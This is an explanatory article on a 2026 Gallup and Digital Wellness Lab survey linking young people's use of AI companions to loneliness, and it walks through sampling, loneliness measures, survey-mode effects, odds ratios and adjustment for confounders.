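# Loneliness among Young Users of AI Companions in the 2026 Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab Report

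## The November 2026 report and its finding on AI and loneliness

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone talks to for company. Many young people use chatbots this way, so researchers have begun to ask how this relates to loneliness. On 17 November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published *Friendship in an Online-Offline World*, a report based on a survey of nearly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, says that a third of the respondents had used AI as a companion and that these users reported more loneliness, though the researchers could not tell why.

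Loneliness is the distress of having less social contact, or poorer contact, than one wants. It differs from being alone. A student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely, and someone who spends most weekends with a book may not be. Because loneliness depends so much on what a person wants, researchers have to ask people about it and can't infer it from a count of friends or evenings out.

AI companionship means using an AI for company or friendship rather than for information or advice. Some people use a dedicated app such as Replika, which gives them a character with a name and a personality that they can talk to for months. Others use general assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies build mainly for questions and tasks but which users can also tell about a bad day. A single conversation can serve both purposes. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend wants advice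 but may also be glad to have someone to talk to, so survey results depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, draw much the same line between social uses of AI and "instrumental" ones, meaning uses that get something done. They cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This figure is a share of messages, while Gallup's finding that a third of young people use AI as a companion is a share of people. Someone who sends ChatGPT hundreds of homework questions and confides in it once adds almost nothing to the first but counts fully in the second. The ChatGPT analysis also excludes conversations in dedicated apps. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The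 Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), which also counts people, comes closer to Gallup's figure, finding that 27% of adult internet users in the United States have significant emotional or social involvement with AI. The ages and questions differ, so the similarity between the two numbers should not carry much weight.

### The two organisations and the funder

Gallup has polled public opinion for more than 90 years and also conducts surveys for clients. On its launch page for the new report, Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital*, the company describes the subject as friendship online and in person, along with digital habits and "emerging AI companionship." So AI is one of several topics in a study of young people's friendships.

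The Digital Wellness Lab is a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School. Michael Rich founded and directs the Lab. In 2025, its staff surveyed thousands of American teenagers about school phone policies and their sense of belonging online and offline, according to the Lab's *2025 Impact Report*. The Lab's *Looking Ahead* lists a study of "parasocial" connections with AI as a research priority. Psychologists use the word for one-sided attachments, such as a fan's feeling for a celebrity.

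The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the friendship study, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1. Pinterest is a platform for finding and saving pictures, typically as ideas for things to make, wear or cook. The Digital Wellness Lab states in a general disclosure that its supporters gave unrestricted research money and took no part in the design, analysis or reporting of its research. If that holds for the friendship study, Pinterest took no part in producing the results. But the disclosure covers the Lab's work as a whole, so it gives weaker assurance than an account of who chose the questions and who saw the drafts of this report.

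Pinterest has a commercial interest in the subject. For much of 2026 it has promoted itself as a platform that sends its users back to offline life, a campaign described in Hutchinson's *Pinterest promotes its role in teen wellbeing* (2026) on the trade site Social Media Today. Pinterest's press release *The wellbeing edit* (2026) presents the platform to teenagers as a place for "doing, not scrolling". Two of the survey's results suit that message. Scrolling through short videos was the only online activity measured that was associated with lower life ratings after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and friendships that included face-to-face meetings were associated with higher ratings, while online-only friendships were not. Short videos are the main content on TikTok and a large part of Instagram, both of which compete with Pinterest for teenagers' time.

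This is a reason to look at which activities the researchers asked about separately, how they worded the questions and what they put first, since a funder's preferences can affect those choices even if every number is accurate. It is not evidence that anyone distorted the results. The finding on AI is less closely related to Pinterest's advertising than the finding on scrolling is.

The arrangement is not new for either partner. Meta commissioned a survey of social connections that Gallup ran in seven countries in 2022. According to Gallup, the two companies consulted academic advisers together from the start of the project through the writing of the report. The Digital Wellness Lab runs a scheme called the Inspired Internet Pledge and lists Pinterest's "founding commitment" to it.

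### The main results

Gallup surveyed 15,925 people between 28 May and 21 August 2026, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. It found that 82% of respondents had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it for companionship. These groups overlap, and most people who used AI for companionship had presumably also used it for information and advice.

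Gault writes at one point that a third of the respondents "had an AI companion" and at another that they had used AI as one. The first phrase suggests an ongoing relationship, but the second could also describe someone who tried it only once.

Gallup calculated the share of young people with close human friends in each of the 16 countries. FingerLakes1 reports that the median share across countries was 93% for a close in-person friend and 37% for a close friend known only online.

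It is less clear whether the three AI figures are also medians, because Gault and Antipov both describe them only as shares of the young people surveyed. The difference is probably small in practice. A median gives Poland as much weight as the United States, which has roughly nine times as many inhabitants, while a share of all respondents depends on how many people Gallup surveyed in each country. Neither can simply be scaled up to estimate the total number of young people with AI companions.

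Together, the figures imply that most young people who have used AI for companionship have a close in-person friend. If 93% of young people have such a friend and 33% have used AI for companionship, only 7 in 100 lack such a friend. Even if all 7 had used AI for companionship, the other 26 of the 33 users would still have a close in-person friend. For most of these users, then, any loneliness they feel cannot come from having no close friend.

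The same holds for friendships online. According to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the survey, only 4% of respondents had close digital relationships and no friend whom they met in person. Among those with close online friends, 68% wanted more time with friends in real life, which is close to the usual definition of loneliness as a gap between the contact people have and the contact they want. Respondents also rated in-person friendships higher, with 41% rating theirs high for support and closeness, compared with 26% for online-only friendships.

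Young people's use of AI varied widely by country. Gault reports that only 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI, for any purpose, at least once a day, compared with about 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. Ratings of AI companions varied even more. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with only 12% in Poland, and in most countries a middling rating was the most common. The researchers warn against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, because people may expect different things from each. That seems right, since a user who wants only a patient listener may rate a chatbot highly for doing something that would not be enough for a close friendship.

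### The finding on loneliness

Respondents who used AI for companionship reported higher levels of loneliness. The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether talking to AI for company changes their social lives, or whether "other circumstances" help to explain the link. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship, but the researchers cautioned that this does not show whether AI "supplements or substitutes for human relationships".

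The caution follows from the survey's cross-sectional design, in which researchers question each person only once. If a 17-year-old girl says in July that she often feels lonely and has used a chatbot for company, both answers may be accurate, but they don't show whether the loneliness began before or after she used the chatbot. Questioning more people this way would not help, because the same information is missing for all 15,925 respondents.

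Such a survey can establish an association, meaning that two things occur together more often than chance would predict, whatever the reason. For example, the researchers also measured "digital attachment", based on the time respondents spent on their favourite platform, their use of the internet in bed at night, and how often they felt lost without a phone. Among those with very high attachment, 42% reported marked loneliness, Век writes, against 20% of those with low attachment. The percentages would be about equal if attachment and loneliness were unrelated, so the association is strong. But the same percentages would appear if late nights online left less time for friends, if lonely people reached for their phones at night, or if an unhappy home led to both.

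Even if users of AI companions are lonelier than other people, the companions may still be helping them. If lonely people are the ones who take up AI companions, and the companions relieve only some of their loneliness, users will still be lonelier on average than everyone else, much as hospital patients are sicker than people living nearby even when treatment helps.

Loneliness was also more common among those who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends than among those who often talked with family or with friends they met in person, according to Gault. Since people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI companions, part of the link between AI and loneliness may reflect the social lives these young people already had. Gallup and the Lab plan a next phase that will examine young people's experiences in more detail, with results due in early 2027. They will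 be much better able to tell whether loneliness or AI use came first if they survey the same respondents again.

The results apply to people aged 15 to 22, a narrower group than "Gen Z", the generation born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. Gallup surveyed that generation in May 2025 by questioning people aged 13 to 28, according to Audacy's *Gen Z's life satisfaction has dropped to its lowest level* (2025), so its members are roughly 14 to 29 in 2026. Ages 15 to 22 cover about half of that range. Nearly all the ages left out are at the upper end, when many people finish their education, move to a new town for work or settle down with a partner, any of which can change how lonely they are.

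## How the survey chose its respondents and asked about AI and loneliness

### Recruitment in 16 countries

Gallup surveyed 15,925 people in 16 countries. According to FingerLakes1, it used nonprobability online samples in 14 countries and interviewed a probability-based sample face to face in the other two. Gault describes the whole survey as online, omitting the face-to-face interviews, and puts the total above 16,000.

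In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. For a face-to-face survey, pollsters typically pick districts at random, then households within them, then one person of the right age in each household. This method can reach young people who have never filled in an online questionnaire. Nonprobability online samples usually come from panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small rewards. Nobody knows how likely any given person was to join, and those who never joined had no chance of taking part. Pollsters often reserve face-to-face interviews for countries where many people lack internet access, which may be why Gallup used both methods.

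News accounts name 11 of the 16 countries. Век lists the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan, Poland, Italy and Spain, and Gault's article adds Canada, Brazil and Australia. If Gallup divided the sample evenly, it surveyed about 1,000 people in each country.

Interviewing ran from late May to late August. In much of the northern hemisphere, that period includes the end of the school year and most of the summer holiday, while in Australia and Brazil it falls in winter, when schools are mostly open. Teenagers who see their friends mainly in class may feel lonelier during the holiday, while those who feel left out at school may feel less lonely. A survey conducted once can't average over the year, so small differences in loneliness between countries could partly reflect whether schools were open.

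### Weighting and margins of error

Pollsters weight answers to correct a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. If girls make up 60% of a sample but half of the country's young people, each girl counts as about 0.83 of a person and each boy as 1.25. Weighting works for characteristics the pollster has measured and has population figures for, such as age, sex and region. It can't do much if the 17-year-old boys on a panel spend more evenings at a computer than other boys their age, because no census records how people spend their evenings.

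Weighting also makes estimates less precise. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points, adjusted for the weights, for Elon University's survey of 1,000 American adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points, so the weighted sample is about as precise as a random sample of 710.

By the same calculation, a result for a country where about 1,000 people answered the Gallup survey would have a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. For all 15,925 respondents together, the margin would be roughly 1 point. These margins cover only random sampling error, and Gallup did not sample randomly from the population in 14 of the 16 countries. In those countries, the margin holds only if the weighted panel behaves like a random sample. The main worry for the survey's overall results is therefore that young people who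 join panels may differ from those who don't, and a larger sample from the same panels would not fix this.

### How a question about loneliness becomes a percentage

Gallup's results distinguish degrees of loneliness. Век gives percentages for "marked" loneliness, and Gault reports that people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. To turn graded answers into a percentage of lonely people, researchers have to choose a cut-off above which someone counts as lonely. Neither article quotes the question or gives the cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the percentage severalfold.

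*Declining Youth Well-being in 200 Countries* (Blanchflower, 2026) reports answers from the EU Loneliness Survey, which the European Commission ran online in all 27 member states. Respondents reported how much of the time they had felt lonely over the past four weeks. Of these, 3.3% said all of the time, 9.8% most of the time, 22.7% some of the time, 27.9% a little of the time and 36.2% none of the time. The share who were lonely is 13% if "lonely" means most or all of the time, 36% if it also includes some of the time, and 64% if it includes any loneliness at all.

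Gallup found marked loneliness among 42% of young people with very high digital attachment and 20% of those with low attachment. The 42% can't be used to show that the first group is lonelier than people in another survey unless both surveys used the same question and cut-off. Comparing it with the 20% is sounder, because Gallup measured both groups in the same way. The cut-off can also affect comparisons within a survey. Users of AI companionship might report occasional loneliness more often than other people but constant loneliness no more often. Only a loose cut-off would then reveal the difference.

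The EU question is a single item that uses the word "lonely". A common alternative is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1970s with 20 items. Large surveys often use a three-item version, which asks how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often", so totals range from 3 to 9. Many researchers count people who score 6 or more as lonely, though this cutoff is a convention with no clinical standing.

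The short scale never uses the word "lonely", which helps with people, perhaps including teenage boys, who find the word embarrassing and would deny being lonely but admit to feeling left out. Using three answers instead of one also reduces some of the random error caused by things like a quarrel that morning or a careless click. Such errors tend to make an association look weaker than it is, because they put some lonely people in the group that is not lonely and vice versa. A single question also mixes different problems. A student with plenty of company but nobody to confide in may give the same answer as one who has just moved to a new city and knows no one, and a chatbot might affect these two students quite differently.

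But the short UCLA scale has its own weakness when used to study AI companions. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might say they hardly ever lack companionship, because they count the chatbot as company. Their loneliness score would then fall even if they felt just as isolated from other people as before. A plain question about loneliness lets respondents decide for themselves whether the chatbot has helped. Researchers would do best to use both measures and compare the results.

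Gallup used a questionnaire to screen for anxiety and depression. According to Век, 51% of respondents with very high digital attachment had symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression, compared with 23% of those with low attachment. FingerLakes1 notes that these are screening results, not diagnoses. Screening questionnaires typically add up several answers and have cut-offs that earlier researchers set by comparing scores with clinical interviews. Loneliness has no diagnosis to compare scores with, so its cut-offs are more a matter of choice.

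Gallup also asked what young people do when they feel lonely. Six in ten often or always scroll through online content, Gault reports, and those who scroll find it about as helpful as others find spending time with someone in person. Unlike separate questions about scrolling and loneliness, this question shows that respondents see the loneliness as coming first. They can be wrong about why they scroll, but the same question about chatbots would give better evidence of why lonely people use them than the association between loneliness and chatbot use does alone.

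### What counts as using AI for companionship

News accounts paraphrase the question about AI companionship differently. Gault writes that 33% "used it as a companion", while Antipov writes in Russian that they used AI for friendly conversation. A boy who jokes with ChatGPT after finishing his homework has had a friendly conversation, but might not say he used it as a companion.

Both articles list the 33% last, after the shares of people who had used AI to look up information and to ask for advice. Since all three figures describe things respondents have done, the most natural reading is that the 33% includes anyone who has used AI for company, whether once or every night. However, a news story could use similar wording for a question limited to, say, the past month. The figure doesn't show that a third of young people have an AI companion. It also doesn't show how many rely on AI for company,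 meaning that they would struggle or feel worse without it, though many may.

The share of young people who use AI daily is an upper limit on the share who could use it daily for company. In a passage Gault quotes, the researchers write that a fifth of young people in the United States, Britain and Canada use AI at least once a day, while nearly half had used it at most a few times in the past month. Even if every daily user in these countries talked to AI for company each day, they would be only 20% of young people there. In Brazil, where almost 40% use AI daily, a third could in principle use it daily for company. A single figure for 16 countries may therefore combine countries where young people occasionally use AI for company with countries where they do so daily.

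Asking young people whether they *have* an AI companion, rather than whether they have ever used AI as one, need not produce a much lower figure. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, and more than a third said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members, which suggests more than a passing experiment. The countries and recruitment differ from Gallup's, so the similarity between the two surveys' figures may be a coincidence.

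Elon University's figure of 27% of American adults online is based on yet another definition. Elon says the polling firm YouGov questioned 4,268 adult internet users on its behalf in May 2026 to find those who used AI companions, and 1,000 of these took the full survey. Rainie and Husser define the group as adults who use AI "for emotional or social purposes". This is broader than companionship, since it would include a widower who asks a chatbot how to patch things up with his son. Elon's announcement describes the same people as having significant emotional or social involvement with AI, which suggests a deeper attachment than the definition requires.

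Besides using AI for company, 67% of the people in Elon's group had used it for advice on health or lifestyle, 41% for finances, 39% for career or education decisions and 31% for family issues. Gallup would presumably count most of these conversations as advice.

Elon's figure is 6 points lower than Gallup's, although its broader definition alone should have made it higher. Age is the most likely reason. Elon's adults include pensioners, who use AI less than young people do, and a group of Americans aged 18 to 22 might well have come out far above 27%. The Digital Wellness Lab's own earlier survey covered people closer in age to Gallup's respondents. The lab's *Staying current with kids’ tech and digital media experiences* describes the sample as nearly 2,850 adolescents in the United States, Brazil and France, which are all in the Gallup survey too. Its questions covered the use of chatbots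 for learning, creativity, advice and "social connection". The last category could include a girl who uses a chatbot to draft messages to her friends, but she would have no reason to tell Gallup that she used AI for companionship.

Surveys that word the question differently also differ in age, country and recruitment, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. Researchers can isolate it by splitting one sample at random and asking half whether they have ever used AI for company and the other half whether they have an AI companion. Apart from chance, any gap between the answers would be due to the wording. Without such a test, it is safest to read the 33% as the share who reported some use of AI for company.

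### Ratings of AI companionship in different countries

Almost half of the Australians who used AI for companionship rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Both figures cover only users, so they come from much smaller groups than the national samples. If a third of about 1,000 respondents in each country were users, about 330 people in each country gave ratings, and the margin of error would be about 5 points in Australia and between 3 and 4 in Poland. With only 150 users in each country, the margins would be about 8 and 5 points, still far too small to explain a gap of 35 points or more.

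Apart from chance, several things could explain the gap, and only some involve AI. People in some countries choose the top of a rating scale more readily than people in others, whatever they are rating. The words for companionship and closeness may not be equally strong in Polish and English. Users may also differ in how they use chatbots. If young Poles mostly try one for company once, out of curiosity, while more young Australians have long conversations with one, Australians will give higher ratings even if the software is identical.

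The ratings of human friends offer a partial check. If young Poles also gave their human friends far fewer high ratings than Australians did, the gap would likely come from how people in the two countries use rating scales. If the two groups rated human friends similarly, the gap would have more to do with the chatbots or the people who use them.

Comparing the Australian figure with the 41% of respondents who rated their in-person friendships high does not show that Australians prefer chatbots to friends. The 41% comes from all the countries together, and Australians may rate their human friends higher than that. The groups also differ, since nearly everyone has an in-person friend to rate, but only people who chose to use AI for company rated an AI companion. Those who disliked it at once may never have counted themselves as users. The researchers also warn that people may expect different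 things from a chatbot and from a friend.

### Loneliness in online surveys and in interviews

Young people seem to report more loneliness online than to an interviewer. Blanchflower found this in the 2023 European Social Survey, in which nearly all respondents were interviewed face to face and 4.6% answered online. Respondents rated how often they had felt lonely in the past week on a scale from 1 to 4. In the interviews, the scores of people aged 18 to 24 and older adults differed by only 0.004 points. Online, young people's loneliness relative to older adults was 0.27 points higher than in the interviews, partly because older adults reported slightly less loneliness online. Young people who answered online scored about 0.19 points higher than those who were interviewed, after adjusting for sex and country. Only about 1,800 people of all ages answered online, so the number under 25 must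 have been small.

The EU Loneliness Survey, conducted entirely online, shows the same pattern more strongly. On its five-point loneliness question, people aged 65 to 74 scored about three-quarters of a point lower than the youngest adults.

In *The Mental Health of the Young in Asia and the Middle East*, Blanchflower and Bryson (2025) found that loneliness there rises with age in telephone surveys but falls with age in online ones. Across 40 outcomes, they found such reversals almost entirely in questions about how people feel. Answers about smoking, drinking, unemployment and physical pain did not reverse. They think the most likely reason is that when a person asks the questions, young people hide feelings they are ashamed of.

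If they are right, online answers about loneliness are more honest, and Blanchflower recommends trusting them. But the people who answer online may differ from those who answer by telephone. In *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode* (2026), the same economists, Blanchflower and Bryson, compared three large surveys in 23 countries and again found the young worse off mainly in online data. They caution that people were not randomly assigned to a survey method. Lonely young people may be more likely to join an online panel, or happy ones more likely to answer the telephone. Privacy makes answers more honest, but an online panel can still miss teenagers who are out with their friends.

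A later paper, Blanchflower (2026), *Youth Well-Being in Twenty Countries from Both CATI and CAWI Surveys*, shows low wellbeing among the young in 20 countries, both in interviews and online. (CATI and CAWI stand for computer-assisted telephone and web interviewing.) The list includes eight of the 11 named countries in the Gallup survey, all except Japan, Poland and Brazil. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Blanchflower included a country only if at least one survey of each kind had already shown low wellbeing there. Still, it establishes that young people's unhappiness in these countries is not purely a product of online surveys. Most of the interview surveys asked about life satisfaction, though, so they provide less evidence about loneliness.

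This probably makes the loneliness percentages in Gallup's 14 online countries higher than interviewers would have obtained. In the two face-to-face countries, loneliness may look lower partly because respondents had to admit to it aloud, perhaps with a parent nearby. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui warn in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* that differences in method seriously weaken comparisons between countries in the Global Flourishing Study, an international survey that also used both interviews and online questionnaires. The same warning applies to any ranking of Gallup's 16 countries by loneliness.

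### When a skewed percentage skews the association

A panel with too many lonely people will overstate how common loneliness is, but it won't necessarily overstate the link between loneliness and AI companionship. Researchers often express such a link as an odds ratio, which is the odds of being lonely among users divided by the odds among everyone else. The odds are the number of lonely people divided by the number who are not. If 3,000 of 10,000 young people use AI for company, and 30% of these users are lonely compared with 20% of the others, the odds are 900 to 2,100 among users and 1,400 to 5,600 among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 1.7.

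Now suppose only some of the 10,000 join an online panel. The invented numbers in the table show how the result depends on who joins.

| Who joins the panel | Lonely among users | Lonely among non-users | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 20% of lonely people and 10% of others | 46% | 33% | 1.7 |
| The same, but 30% of lonely users | 56% | 33% | 2.6 |
| 10% of people who are neither lonely nor users, 20% of people who are one or the other, 30% of people who are both | 39% | 33% | 1.3 |

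When lonely people join at twice the rate of others, whether or not they use AI, loneliness in the sample rises from 23% to 37% but the odds ratio stays the same. The odds ratio grows if lonely AI users are especially likely to join, as they might be if they spend most of their free time online. In the last row, loneliness and AI use each add the same amount to a person's chance of joining, and the odds ratio shrinks. Panel recruitment could therefore have made the association Gallup found stronger or weaker than it is among young people generally, and weighting by age and sex would not show which.

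Hidden loneliness has a similar effect. If half of all lonely people deny it, users and non-users alike, the shares in the example fall from 30% and 20% to 15% and 10%. The gap halves, but users are still one and a half times as likely to report loneliness. If one group hides more than the other, the survey method can change associations as well as percentages. This appears to happen with age, because young people hold back more than older people in front of an interviewer, and the link between age and loneliness changes direction as a result. Blanchflower and colleagues re-examined 23 earlier studies that had used the Global Flourishing Study without accounting for the survey method, and found that the results of each differed between interviews and online answers.

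All of Gallup's respondents are young, so the survey avoids differences in candour between young and old, but users and non-users of AI companionship could still differ in candour. A 16-year-old might not want to tell a stranger that they talk to a chatbot for company. In a face-to-face interview, teenagers frank enough to admit this may also be frank enough to admit that they are lonely, and the two answers would then be linked even if AI companionship and loneliness were not. Online questionnaires reduce this problem because respondents have less reason to hide either. Pooling the two interview countries with the online ones creates another risk. If fewer people in the interview countries admit to loneliness and to AI companionship, the pooled data will show a link caused by the interview method. Researchers can avoid this by comparing users with non-users within each country.

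## How large the association is

News articles by Gault and Antipov report that users of AI companionship in the Gallup survey were lonelier than other respondents. Neither article gives percentages, an odds ratio or a confidence interval, or specifies whom the researchers compared the users with. Gault writes that users reported "higher levels of loneliness", which suggests a higher average score. Antipov writes that they felt socially isolated more often, which suggests a larger share of lonely people.

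In a survey of 15,925 people, even a small difference in loneliness can be statistically significant. Suppose a third of respondents used AI for companionship, and 32% of them were lonely, compared with 30% of the rest. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, even allowing for weighting, so the researchers could report a difference. The phrase "higher levels of loneliness" would be accurate whether 32% or 60% of the users were lonely.

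### Odds and odds ratios

If p is the share of a group who are lonely, the formulas for the odds and the odds ratio are

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = (odds among users) / (odds among non-users)

An odds ratio of 1 means loneliness is equally common in both groups, and a ratio above 1 means it is more common among users.

In an invented example, 30% of non-users are lonely, so their odds of being lonely are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the users' odds are 0.64. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a share, so 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%, of users are lonely. With an odds ratio of 2, the users' odds are 0.86 and their share is 46%.

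Here, "50% higher odds" means that 39% of users are lonely instead of 30%. That is 9 percentage points more, or 30% more likely. If users were 50% more likely to be lonely, their share would be 45%. Doubling the odds would raise the share from 30% to 46%, while doubling the likelihood would raise it to 60%. Odds grow faster than shares because they divide the number of lonely people by the number who aren't lonely, so each person who becomes lonely raises the first number and lowers the second. For example, when a share rises from 50% to 75%, it grows by half, but the odds triple from 1 to 3.

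The difference depends on how common loneliness is to begin with, as these illustrative figures show.

| Lonely among non-users | Lonely among users if the odds ratio is 1.5 | Lonely among users if the odds ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 30% | 39% | 46% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages of users and non-users who are lonely when few people are lonely, but much larger when many are. An odds ratio of 1.5 can mean 2 or 10 extra lonely people in every 100 users, so it is of limited use without the percentage of non-users who are lonely. That percentage depends on the cut-off for loneliness and on the survey method.

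In the survey, 42% of respondents with very high digital attachment had marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. These figures give odds of 0.72 and 0.25, and an odds ratio of 2.9. But the very high attachment group was only 2.1 times as likely to be markedly lonely, so describing the odds ratio as "nearly three times as likely" would overstate the gap considerably.

Век reports that young people with a good in-person friendship had about twice the "шансы" of belonging to the group with the highest wellbeing as those without one. The word means odds in Russian statistics but chances in everyday Russian, so the result is easy to misread. If 30% of those without such a friendship were in the top group, doubled odds would put 46% of those with one there, while doubled chances would put 60% there. Because the result is about wellbeing, neither reading gives an odds ratio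 for loneliness.

### Whom the users are compared with

The two-thirds of respondents who had not used AI for companionship are a mixed group. Some hardly use AI, while others use it every day for homework. Since 82% of respondents had used AI to look up information and 33% had used it for companionship, at least 49% had used it for information but not companionship. That is nearly three-quarters of those who had not used it for companionship.

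Comparing companionship users with everyone else therefore mixes two questions: whether AI users are lonelier than people who don't use AI, and whether those who use it for companionship are lonelier than other AI users. Suppose 39% of companionship users are lonely, compared with 35% of the 49 people who use AI only for other things and 16% of the 18 who don't use it. The odds ratio for loneliness is 1.5 when companionship users are compared with everyone else, 30% of whom are lonely. It is 1.2 when they are compared only with people who use AI for other things. Most of the apparent link with companionship would then come from differences between people who use AI and people who don't.

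The narrower comparison is more useful for most purposes. A parent whose daughter already uses ChatGPT for schoolwork wants to know whether it matters that she also confides in it, and comparing her with teenagers who never use AI doesn't help much with that.

### What adjustment does

Adjustment means comparing people who are alike on other characteristics. In the following invented example, AI companionship and loneliness are unrelated within each country, but both are more common in Country A.

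| | Country A | Country B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who are lonely | 200 of 500 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 240 of 700 (34%) |
| Non-users who are lonely | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 360 of 1,300 (28%) |
| Odds ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Pooling the countries produces an odds ratio of 1.4 because most of the users live in the lonelier country. Adjusting for country brings the ratio back to 1 by comparing users with non-users in the same country before combining the results.

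Gallup adjusted at least some of its results for respondents' characteristics. The news accounts fully list those characteristics for only one analysis, which found that respondents with none of the kinds of friendship in the report were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. In a passage that Gault quotes, the researchers write that this link "remains substantial" after they account for country of residence, gender, age, how urban the respondent's area is, and the quality of the relationship with a parent or caregiver. Gault mentions no adjustment for the finding on AI and loneliness. That finding may simply compare users with everyone else, in which case differences between countries could explain part of it, as in the table.

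Sorting respondents into matching groups soon becomes impractical. With 16 countries, two genders, eight ages, three kinds of area and three levels of caregiver relationship, there would be 2,304 groups with about seven respondents in each. Researchers therefore typically use logistic regression, a model that estimates all the characteristics together:

ln(odds of loneliness) = a + b × (AI companionship) + c × (age) + d × (gender) + …

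Here ln is the natural logarithm, and AI companionship is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else. The computer calculates the values of a, b, c and d that fit the answers as closely as possible. The adjusted odds ratio for AI companionship is e^b, so a b of 0.405 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.5. The model can handle small groups because it assumes that AI companionship multiplies the odds of loneliness by the same factor for everyone, whether they are 15-year-old boys in rural Poland or 22-year-old women in Tokyo. Researchers can add terms that let the factor vary, but each added term makes the estimates less precise.

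Adjusting for a characteristic can change an odds ratio even when that characteristic didn't distort the comparison, so the difference between the unadjusted and adjusted odds ratios doesn't reliably show how much of the association other characteristics explain. Suppose half of all young people are shy, shy people are no more likely than others to use AI for company, and the odds ratio for loneliness between users and non-users is exactly 2 in both groups. If 10% of non-users who aren't shy and 50% of shy non-users are lonely, then 18% of users who aren't shy and 67% of shy users are lonely. Averaged over both groups, 30% of non-users and 42% of users are lonely, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.7. Adjusting for shyness would raise it to 2. For this reason, adjusted percentages are often easier to interpret than adjusted odds ratios.

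If the researchers used the same five characteristics to model AI and loneliness, they would leave out several things the survey measured, including household finances, safety at home, symptoms of anxiety and depression, and whether respondents had online-only friends. Having online-only friends is an obvious variable to include because it is linked with AI companionship. The model would also have no measure of how lonely respondents were before they first talked to a chatbot for company, which probably matters more than any of the other omissions.

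Adjusting for every available characteristic would not solve the problem either. Suppose a boy spends his evenings with a chatbot, lets his friendships weaken and becomes lonely as a result. Comparing him only with boys whose friendships are equally weak would hide the harm the researchers were looking for.

### The survey's other associations with loneliness

Respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. For friends known only online, the researchers write that "no comparable difference appears" between levels of friendship quality. People who rated an online-only friendship highly were about as lonely as those who gave one a low rating, or at least any gap was much smaller than for in-person friends. Gault describes this as online friendships having the same effect on loneliness whatever their quality, but the survey can't establish that they have any effect.

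Small numbers are unlikely to explain this. About 37% of respondents had a close online-only friend, and 26% of those, or roughly 1,500 people, gave the friendship a high rating. If about as many gave a low rating, a 4-point gap in loneliness between the two groups would probably have been visible.

Loneliness and poor in-person friendship are linked partly by definition, because loneliness includes distress over poor contact, and someone who rates a close friendship poorly is already reporting poor contact. A bad mood could also make respondents report more loneliness and rate their friendships lower. But if mood were the main reason for the link, lonely respondents should have rated their online-only friendships lower too, and they apparently didn't. The link between loneliness and in-person friendship therefore seems to reflect more than respondents' mood when they filled in the questionnaire.

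AI companionship doesn't overlap with the definition of loneliness in this way, since using a chatbot for company doesn't imply that a person's human contact is poor. Its odds ratio could therefore be more surprising than the one for in-person friendship, even if it turned out to be smaller.

Respondents who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends were lonelier than those who often talked with family or in-person friends, but the two groups overlap. A girl who messages her classmates in the afternoon and plays games with strangers at night belongs to both, and counting people like her in both groups narrows the difference in loneliness between them. Suppose 40% of those who talk only with strangers or online-only friends are lonely, compared with 20% of those who talk only with family or in-person friends and 30% of those who do both. If people who do both make up half of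 each group, the reported shares would be 35% and 25%, a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

This compares one kind of frequent contact with another, rather than users of AI with non-users, and someone who talks with nobody online is in neither group. It therefore doesn't show whether people who often talk with strangers are lonelier than people who never do.

Frequent scrolling through short videos was also associated with greater loneliness, according to FingerLakes1. Of all these associations, the news coverage gives percentages only for the one with digital attachment, and its odds ratio of 2.9 compares respondents near the two ends of a scale. Such a comparison generally gives a larger ratio than splitting all respondents into two groups, such as those who have used AI for company and those who haven't. If the odds ratio for AI companionship were 1.5, that would therefore not show that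 digital attachment matters about twice as much.

The coverage provides no basis for ranking AI companionship above or below the other factors linked with loneliness. Gault writes that young people's material conditions shape how they form friendships more than chatbots or social media do, but cites only the analysis of trusted adults, which concerns having no friends and does not measure income or loneliness.

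### What a given odds ratio would mean for individuals

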